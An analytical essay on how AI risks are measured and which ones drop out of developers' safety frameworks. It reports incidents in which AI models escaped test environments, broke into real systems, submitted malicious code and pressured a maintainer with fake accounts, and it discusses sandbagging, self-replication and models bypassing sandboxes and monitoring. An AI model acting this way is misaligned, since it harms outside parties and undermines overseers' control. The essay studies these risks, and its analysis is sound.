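Even the upper bound of 0.75 attacks a year is too low, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Models from 2023 could do much less than those of late 2026, so the earlier years are weak evidence of the current danger. GPT-6 Astra had been public for about three months by early December. Using only that period gives an upper bound of 12 attacks a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate.

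Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Texas City

The chemical industry learned that even plentiful harm data can mislead if they cover the wrong kind of accident. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

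BP had relied on the low rate of personal injuries at the refinery as a sign that the refinery was safe. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in its 2007 investigation report that this rate did not give a true picture of the danger. Most workplace injuries are things like falls, cuts and strained backs, which have little to do with explosions. A company can reduce them with handrails and better gloves without making an overfilled tower any less likely.

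Information about earlier events would have been more useful. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the previous decade or so, and most of the tower's recent startups had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels. BP had not properly investigated these events, perhaps because nobody was hurt.

The American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that treats such events as indicators in their own right. Companies count large releases of dangerous material, then smaller ones, then occasions when a safety system was activated. They also track lapses in routine work, such as overdue inspections. Events near the bottom of this list are less serious than the rare ones near the top, but common enough to show a trend.

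Most of the available data on AI harm resemble BP's injury rate. Developers should try to reduce scams and bad medical advice, but fewer complaints about them would be very weak evidence that a model won't escape its test environment or help someone make a pathogen, because those outcomes result from different failures.

### Near misses in 2026

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Near misses are better evidence of danger than capability scores because something has gone wrong in the real world. Unlike death counts, they also let investigators assess the danger before a disaster happens.

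The Hugging Face intrusion was one of many such events in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The companies whose systems the models entered might fairly object to calling these near misses, since the harm to them was real, though far smaller than it could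 have been.

These events also avoid most attribution problems. The developer or tester was running the model and could record what it did, so nobody has to guess whether AI was involved or which model was responsible.

Investigating incidents can answer questions that a test score cannot. In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, rather than harmlessly playing along. It found no attempt at concealment.

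During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute says no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. That is good evidence against the idea that such models attack only when it appears that nobody can get hurt. However, the original test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how often the public version would do the same.

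Near misses are also common enough to count. If developers reported 36 in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 25 to 50. A rise to 72 the next year would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the events were independent. Several incidents with the same cause, such as one configuration mistake, should count for less than independent ones.

To get from near misses to catastrophes, an assessor would need one more number:

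expected severe events per year = near misses per year × chance that each becomes severe

If that chance were 1%, 36 near misses a year would imply 0.36 severe events a year. If it were 0.01%, they would imply one about every 280 years. Nobody knows the chance, so near-miss counts are much better at showing whether danger is rising or falling than how large it is. In that respect they are like midpoint indicators, though they are much closer to the damage than test scores are.

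A count can also fall because companies stop looking for incidents or stop reporting them. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents voluntarily, and California sued OpenAI four months after its disclosure. The lawsuit may be justified, but it may also discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. Aviation deals with this problem by separating reports from punishment. NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976, and US regulators generally don't penalize pilots for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't seem to offer developers similar protection from penalties.

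## How hard-to-measure risks drop out of frameworks

Developers can count near misses only for the dangers they monitor, and their safety frameworks strongly influence which dangers those are. A risk that a framework leaves out has no threshold and triggers no safeguards. Omitting a risk from a total of expected harm has the same effect as estimating its harm at zero.

### OpenAI's entry test

The Preparedness Framework fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta:

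1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021.
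5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria, so the company could consider a danger plausible, enormous, new and irreversible and still not track it, because nobody had designed a good test. At best, the danger would become a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

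The plausibility criterion also excludes dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The framework's first version listed "unknown unknowns" as a separate concern. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the second version, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to add such dangers only once they become known. In the month it published the second version, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The flattery was a surprise of this kind, though far below the framework's definition of severe.

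OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category in April 2025. One reason was that the fissile material and specialized equipment needed to build a nuclear weapon are very hard to get, which suggests the risk is low. The necessary expertise is also classified. This keeps it from attackers, but it also means, as OpenAI acknowledged, that the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz accepted the change because he considered biological weapons by far the larger threat.

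The argument from secrecy is weaker for radiological weapons, which can be as simple as ordinary explosives packed with radioactive material. OpenAI put radiological and nuclear risks in one category and gave nuclear risks priority because they are probably much more severe. Yet in Amazon's trial of written attack plans, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A written plan is far from a working weapon, but the trial suggests that a company can measure part of the radiological risk.

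OpenAI also split its old category for model autonomy. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own became a research category because the threat models were not yet "sufficiently mature". Mowshowitz replied that RepliBench, a new benchmark for this ability, showed models getting close to it. That result doesn't resolve OpenAI's objection, which was about the path from replication to harm. Anthropic had downgraded its own replication threshold in October 2024 because it no longer believed that the level it had chosen warranted stronger safeguards.

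### Persuasion

Version 1 of the framework also had a category for persuasion. A model would have been rated Critical if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. Version 2 does not include persuasion, even as a research category.

OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet it. It added that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

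Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI excluded persuasion mainly because of the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording is compatible with this, since it refers to "the criteria for inclusion" in the plural. Mowshowitz grants that a harm people can repair later may not belong in such a framework, but argues that persuasion could prevent the repair, because people whom a model had convinced would see nothing to fix.

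Even taken at face value, the severity criterion is biased toward harms that can be measured in deaths, grave injuries or dollars. A propaganda campaign that brought down an elected government might do great damage without causing enough deaths, injuries or financial loss to meet the criterion.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted experts who were divided over the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states than to others. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of risks just as their models came closer to posing them.

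An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. The researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good, and Goldman and Kahn cite research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI itself didn't give the difficulty of measuring persuasion as a reason for the change.

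Persuasion has since partly returned because of the law. The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal compliance document, covers harmful manipulation, though without capability tiers.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Cyberattacks dropped out of Anthropic's framework more gradually. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed "cyber operations" separately from the risks that had thresholds. The entry described a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. It promised to keep assessing the risk and to decide in a later version. In a footnote, Anthropic also postponed commitments on persuasion, which it didn't yet understand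 well enough.

The decision never came. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has no entry for cyber operations. The closest it comes to explaining the omission is a general remark that Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anterola and colleagues say the category was dropped "without resolving the deferral".

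In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic came to see catastrophic harm from cyberattacks as unlikely. Their guess fits the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of ransomware could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition, without fundamentally destabilizing global systems.

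Severity probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that helping novices make chemical and biological weapons doesn't have "maximal" stakes either, but Anthropic kept a threshold for it.

Anthropic dropped the category at an unfortunate time. In April, its Claude Mythos Preview took over one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity about six months after Anthropic dropped the category.

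Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since February without restoring cyber operations. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company's August risk report analyzes the same three dangers, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to exclude them "even now".

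Anthropic was still running cybersecurity tests, since the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026 happened during them. But its policy doesn't set a level in advance at which Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, so outsiders can't hold it to one. Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties may fill some of this gap, because California's law counts certain cyberattacks as catastrophic risks.

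### What common benchmarks leave out

A risk can also drop out when a framework or law names it but the usual tests don't cover it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities that developers should consider under the European code of practice. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions into the code's categories, and had experts label a sample of 597 to check the results.

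On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, which left about 7% for everything else. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or do AI research on its own.

The zeros are less surprising given the six benchmarks studied: MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. These mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, and MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions. It's hard to imagine an exam question that would show whether a model can copy itself to another server. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although writing code is a large part of AI research. Their result is good evidence, as they concluded, that a developer can't meet the code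 with popular benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these abilities.

Specialized tests include RepliBench, which covers self-replication, and control evaluations, which are relevant to evading oversight. For AI research, the newer approach is to track the pace of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues propose establishing the normal trend and checking whether a new model departs from it.

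Anthropic's July policy has a similar trigger. Its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. Suppose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. An indicator like this could easily come too late, though Anthropic reduces the problem by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones.

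The same threshold shows how a risk can remain in a framework while most of it goes untested. The threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Anthropic has other reasons, including that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. But these tests could miss a model that transformed weapons development first.

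### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms build up gradually, without a single identifiable event. People may lose trust in what they read, a few companies or officials may gain control over decisions that many people used to share, or humans may hand over so many choices to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. The main documents from OpenAI and Anthropic only partly cover these harms.

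| Framework | Loss of trust in information | Concentration of power | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No category since persuasion was removed | No category | Only loss of control through rapid self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In part, as harmful manipulation | Not among the risk areas OpenAI lists | In part, as loss of control |
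| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No threshold | In part, under automated research | Only sabotage by misaligned systems |

Anthropic's framework partly covers concentrated power. Its threshold for automated research refers to rapid disruptions of the global balance of power. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make sure that insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", can't get around the rules on using the model. But Anthropic says it can't promise to follow this recommendation alone. The recommendation is also aimed at insiders causing a catastrophe, and wouldn't apply to a company that became dominant through ordinary sales.

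OpenAI's five criteria help explain the gaps. Gradual loss of human influence might well be irremediable by the time anyone noticed it. But no test of a single model could track it, because it depends on what millions of people and institutions decide to delegate to AI. It also might not kill anyone or reduce economic output, which might even rise. It therefore has little chance of becoming a tracked category, even if it is likely to happen.

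Anterola and colleagues observe that automated AI research could worsen both concentration of power and loss of control, so a threshold for it offers some indirect protection against these risks. The threshold helps only if the harm begins with a burst of AI progress. Slow change caused by widespread use of ordinary models wouldn't trigger it.

The law has similar gaps. The California and New York laws count an event as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident. The European code is broader as written, and its systemic risks include severe threats to democracy, according to a summary by Prandi and colleagues. But Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft that made testing for such threats voluntary.

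### The case for a narrow framework

There are good reasons to limit a framework to a few risk categories. Each category needs a threat model, tests, experts and safeguards. A company that promises to track every risk will probably track most of them badly, and nobody could tell when it had broken that promise. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

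Anthropic's experience offers some evidence for this view. It used to require a full round of testing after every three months of improvements to a model, and found that frequent evaluations were taking its teams away from more thorough ones and from improving their methods. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who write it predict the future well. Otherwise it can divert safety staff from more important work, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule they find unreasonable, and provoke a backlash against safety work. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending its decision to loosen its commitments, but the problems he describes are real.

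In Karnofsky's best example, Anthropic's policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, in the area of chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without a very similar policy, because the work required many busy departments to cooperate. If that's right, leaving cyberattacks out of the policy removed one of the main things that could have led to the same effort in that area.

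In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) start from system safety, the engineering discipline that developed around aircraft and nuclear plants. It has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. They argue that AI safety should add psychological harm but not "systemic" harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

Fearnley and colleagues object to including systemic harms partly for practical reasons. Such harms are indirect, take a long time and depend on politics, culture and economics, so engineers can't identify, analyze and evaluate them with existing methods. Their other objection concerns the meaning of safety. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. With so many responsibilities, the agency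 would have trouble fulfilling any of them.

Fearnley and colleagues argue that psychological harm fits existing safety methods better, because researchers have made progress in identifying and analyzing psychological risks. Social media laws also offer a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological", though many such laws don't spell out what counts as psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues would count any emotional or mental suffering, including brief distress, but would call a system unsafe only if the risk was unacceptable. OpenAI's later figures on users in distress support their view that companies can study such harm, though the figures don't show how much of the distress the chatbot caused.

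Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harms to "ethical AI", a broader field that covers social, political and economic harm. This division of labor makes sense, because safety engineers are probably the wrong people to judge the health of a democracy. But that is an argument about methods, and is no reason to think that systemic harms are smaller or less likely than psychological ones. The division also works only if someone in ethical AI has the authority to delay a release, as OpenAI's leadership can when a model crosses a cyber threshold.

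The range of risks that an assessment covers can also change. Engineers once left environmental damage out of safety assessments, too, and began to include it with help from specialists in other fields.

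## Ways to keep hard-to-measure risks in the assessment

Life cycle assessment also has to deal with harm that nobody can quantify, such as the effects of chemicals that toxicologists have barely studied. Speakers at the Brighton workshop in 2000 proposed two ways to keep such harm in the assessment.

### A separate index and a borrowed price

Hofstetter wanted a "parallel precautionary index", a second score reported next to the damage estimate. The estimate would cover effects that scientists can model, and the index would record the gaps. Bare and colleagues give no formula for the index, but they compare it to the crude chemical scores that Pennington used to check an elaborate model.

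Suppose a barrel of solvent A is estimated to cause the loss of three hours of healthy life, and a barrel of solvent B two. B also lasts for decades and builds up in fish, and toxicologists have tested it only for cancer. B has the lower damage estimate, but A would score better on the index, which would also show that B may look better only because research is missing. The buyer would still have to decide whether the precaution of choosing A is worth an estimated extra hour of healthy life lost per barrel.

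Krewitt suggested a price for impacts that nobody could yet quantify as damage, which in 2000 included global warming. The price would be the cost of meeting a target that society has set. If the most expensive ton of carbon dioxide that a government has committed to avoiding costs €60 to avoid, the government is acting as if a ton does at least €60 of damage. (The figure is invented.)

Basing a carbon price on an emissions target gives the risk a value other than zero, but the price reflects political will more than damage. A weak target produces a low price. Cheaper solar panels also lower the price, even though a ton of carbon dioxide does as much damage as before.

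For AI, the nearest equivalent is what a company spends on safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring would add about $20 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, which implies that the company values monitoring at that much or more. But this is one company's preference, and governments have not set targets for AI risk from which a price for society as a whole could be calculated.

### Numbers and words

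Hofstetter also warned that when people weigh categories against one another, numbers influence them much more than descriptions do. Greg Norris of the consultancy Sylvatica argued that people should leave unquantified information out of the weighting, because it would affect the decision in ways nobody could control.

Norris's rule has some merit because a panel member who reads "possible effects on the immune system" might treat the effects as trivial or as decisive, and nobody could tell which from the final weights. But leaving the phrase out also affects the decision, because the effects then get no weight. The rule seems acceptable only if something outside the weighted score can still change the outcome, such as Hofstetter's index or a ban on certain substances. The workshop did not settle the question.

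The European Commission later tried a compromise in its Environmental Footprint, a standard method for assessing products. In 2018 its Joint Research Centre published weights for 16 impact categories, based partly on surveys of the public and of experts. It multiplied each weight by a "robustness factor", which was lower where the data and models were poor, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Five of the categories show the effect:

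| Category | Weight before adjustment | Robustness factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 12.9% | 0.87 | 21.1% |
| Particulate matter | 5.5% | 0.87 | 9.0% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 6.8% | 0.17 | 2.1% |
| Human toxicity, other effects | 5.9% | 0.17 | 1.8% |
| Toxicity to freshwater life | 6.1% | 0.17 | 1.9% |

Before the adjustment, the three toxicity categories together had more weight than climate change. Afterward they had less than a third of the weight of climate change, even though people's views on the importance of cancer had not changed.

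The adjustment is defensible for comparing similar products. If toxicity scores are mostly noise, a large gap between two detergents probably overstates the real difference, and shrinking the gap gives a better guess. But the adjustment is a bad way to decide how much toxicity matters overall, because when the data are poor, the true damage could be much higher or much lower than the estimate.

During the method's pilot phase, the Commission left toxicity out when identifying a product's most important impacts. It brought the three toxicity categories back after revising the factors for individual chemicals, but kept their low weights. A similar adjustment for AI would shift weight from pandemics to phishing, because there are good records of fraud and almost none of biological attacks.

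### A second list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets duties for its five Research Categories, even though they have no thresholds. The categories are acting for long periods without human direction, sandbagging, replicating and surviving independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework.

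OpenAI also lists a possible response for each category. If a model might be sandbagging, for example, testers should find a way around it or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. This is a good idea because it lets a poorly understood risk affect the results for tracked risks.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have promoted any of the five to its tracked list. In November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in the same three categories the framework had tracked since April 2025. The framework sets no deadlines for the research, so a category can stay on the second list indefinitely.

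Putting a risk on the second list also doesn't guarantee protection against it. In April 2025, OpenAI warned in the framework that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine its control of every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It had failed to contain a danger that it had described fairly accurately.

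### Thresholds without tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind called the level exploratory and said it would keep working on measuring the risk.

Publishing a threshold early gives a company a reason to develop a test for it, and outsiders can ask whether each new model has reached the threshold. But a vague threshold may fit almost any result. If the threshold is that a model "substantially" changes people's opinions, that could mean changing one mind in ten or one in two. A study of changed opinions also doesn't show whether people would act on them in an election.

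A company can also rewrite a vague threshold once a model seems to meet it. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's discussion of its higher biological threshold in the April 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that many models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons if the wording was taken "at face value". It thought this reading missed the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording.

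Mowshowitz discusses later changes to Anthropic's thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". A threshold that a company can revise after a model meets it does little to constrain the company, though Anthropic may well be right that the old wording was poor.

### A duty to look further

The European code of practice requires developers who sign it to look for risks beyond those it specifies. They must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify others, including threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

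The duty's effect depends on the developer's judgment. A developer could list a loss of public trust as a possible risk, conclude that its own model contributes too little to matter, and assess the risk no further. The EU's AI Office could object, but it would need its own evidence.

Some harms need to be assessed in ways other than testing the model. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) point to damage from making AI systems, such as exploitative mining for the metals in chips, low-paid data labeling and the energy used in training. They propose borrowing four practices from other industries: impact assessments, reporting and auditing, sustainable investing, and certification by outside organizations.

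An auditor can inspect a mine or a data-labeling firm without knowing what the finished model can do. However, Thomas and colleagues found that most of these practices were still immature or poorly applied to this kind of harm from AI. Their list of harms also includes declining trust in institutions, for which an auditor has no site to inspect.

### Ranges in place of one number

Assessors can sometimes give a range for a risk when they can't defend a single number. Suppose a failure in AI systems that run public services has between a 0.1% and a 2% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth between $10 million and $200 million a year. If it costs $5 million, it is worthwhile at every value in the range, and if it costs $300 million, at none. If it costs $50 million, somebody has to decide how cautious to be. (All of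 these numbers are invented.)

A developer could act on the top of the estimated range for every risk. That would keep poorly understood risks in the assessment, but it would also direct the most money to the risks people understand least.

For the most extreme outcomes, even a range may be little more than a guess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no probability for human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. It breaks the paths to them into steps. In the disempowerment case, people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose real influence, and then lose any realistic way to regain it.

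Each step toward the final outcome needs its own evidence. For example, researchers could count how often officials overrule an AI system, or check whether an agency could still do its work without one. These would be midpoint indicators, and there is no reliable way yet to convert them into a probability of the final outcome.

### Safeguards until tests rule a risk out

Developers can also apply safeguards until their tests rule a risk out, instead of waiting for evidence that the risk exists. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as meeting its High threshold for biology without definitive evidence that it did. Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold after an uplift trial could not rule out that it had.

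This rule leads to more protection when a risk is poorly measured, whereas the Environmental Footprint's robustness factors give poorly measured harms less weight. The rule also gives a developer that finds the safeguards burdensome a reason to improve its tests. But it works only for risks that somebody has already identified and knows how to guard against.

A strict version might also make safeguards permanent, since failing to find an ability in a model doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Companies may accept a permanent block on some virology questions, but they are much less likely to accept a permanent ban on using their models for AI research.

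### Automated AI research

Faster AI research doesn't injure anyone directly, but it could make several other dangers worse. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold for this risk on a departure from the normal rate of AI progress, not on an estimate of expected harm.

A change in trend takes time to detect. Suppose an index of benchmark scores has been rising by one point a month and starts rising by two. If each model's score is uncertain by four points, the gap between the trends takes about four months to exceed the uncertainty:

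months to detect = uncertainty / (new rate − old rate) = 4 / (2 − 1) = 4

By then, the developer has made progress that would have taken eight months at the old pace. (These numbers are invented.) The research behind the scores also happened before anyone could test the resulting models.

OpenAI deals with this delay by using both a leading and a lagging indicator. Its framework rates a model Critical for self-improvement if the model is a superhuman research scientist, which is the leading indicator, or if it causes the fivefold speed-up in producing new generations of models, which is the lagging one. The speed-up must last for several months, and after three months a developer would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Early warning therefore depends on the leading indicator, but the framework doesn't specify a test for it.

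Tests of individual research tasks have become less useful for this purpose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models have saturated Anthropic's best ones.

Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about how they used its models. In May, METR reviewed that evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 and models no more capable than it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators.

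### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Part of the threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

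Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the organization's assessment of Anthropic, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose the two normally contribute equally to progress. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

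(1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that labor would have to be about four to nine times as productive, allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up. By now the figure may be nearer ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

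In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### METR's November review

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had not yet sped up the company's research by a factor of two. METR had access to the private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

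METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

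On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Brinsa, the benchmark analysis produced an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger. METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase.

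With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. For biological weapons, some developers act when they can't rule the risk out. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed in August, because it had already said in its private report that it was plausible the acceleration exceeded a factor of two.

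On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

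Under its policy, Anthropic would at this point record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats from both staff and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. None of these steps requires an estimate of how much harm faster research would do.

Relying on expectations can give earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and METR said they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

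## How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Readers of METR's redacted assessment have to judge from incomplete evidence. Developers and regulators make most decisions about AI risk the same way, and they disagree about which kind of evidence should count most.

### Acting on capability

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind favors acting on evidence of capability and rejects waiting for conclusive evidence as "not a viable option for severe harms". It accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It also defers addressing some risks until it knows more about the capabilities behind them, and expects to foresee those risks in time to respond.

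This is one side of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, the choice between rules that may not work and delays that may leave people unprotected. They say the choice is harder because the best models improve from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. They add that developers know things about their models that policymakers don't, such as which safety problems arose during development.

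### Acting on marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging models that anyone can download by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already create. They ask assessors to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, show what the model adds, consider how easily new defenses could respond, and state their assumptions.

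Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that the studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that they were wrong. In two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Astra's abilities have since made the first judgment out of date. The second judgment shows that considering marginal risk can favor action, since it concerns a harm for which the main safety frameworks have no threshold.

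The Frontier Model Forum also treats heightened marginal risk as a reason to include a danger in a framework. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says this approach is generally sensible and that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. The problem is choosing the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

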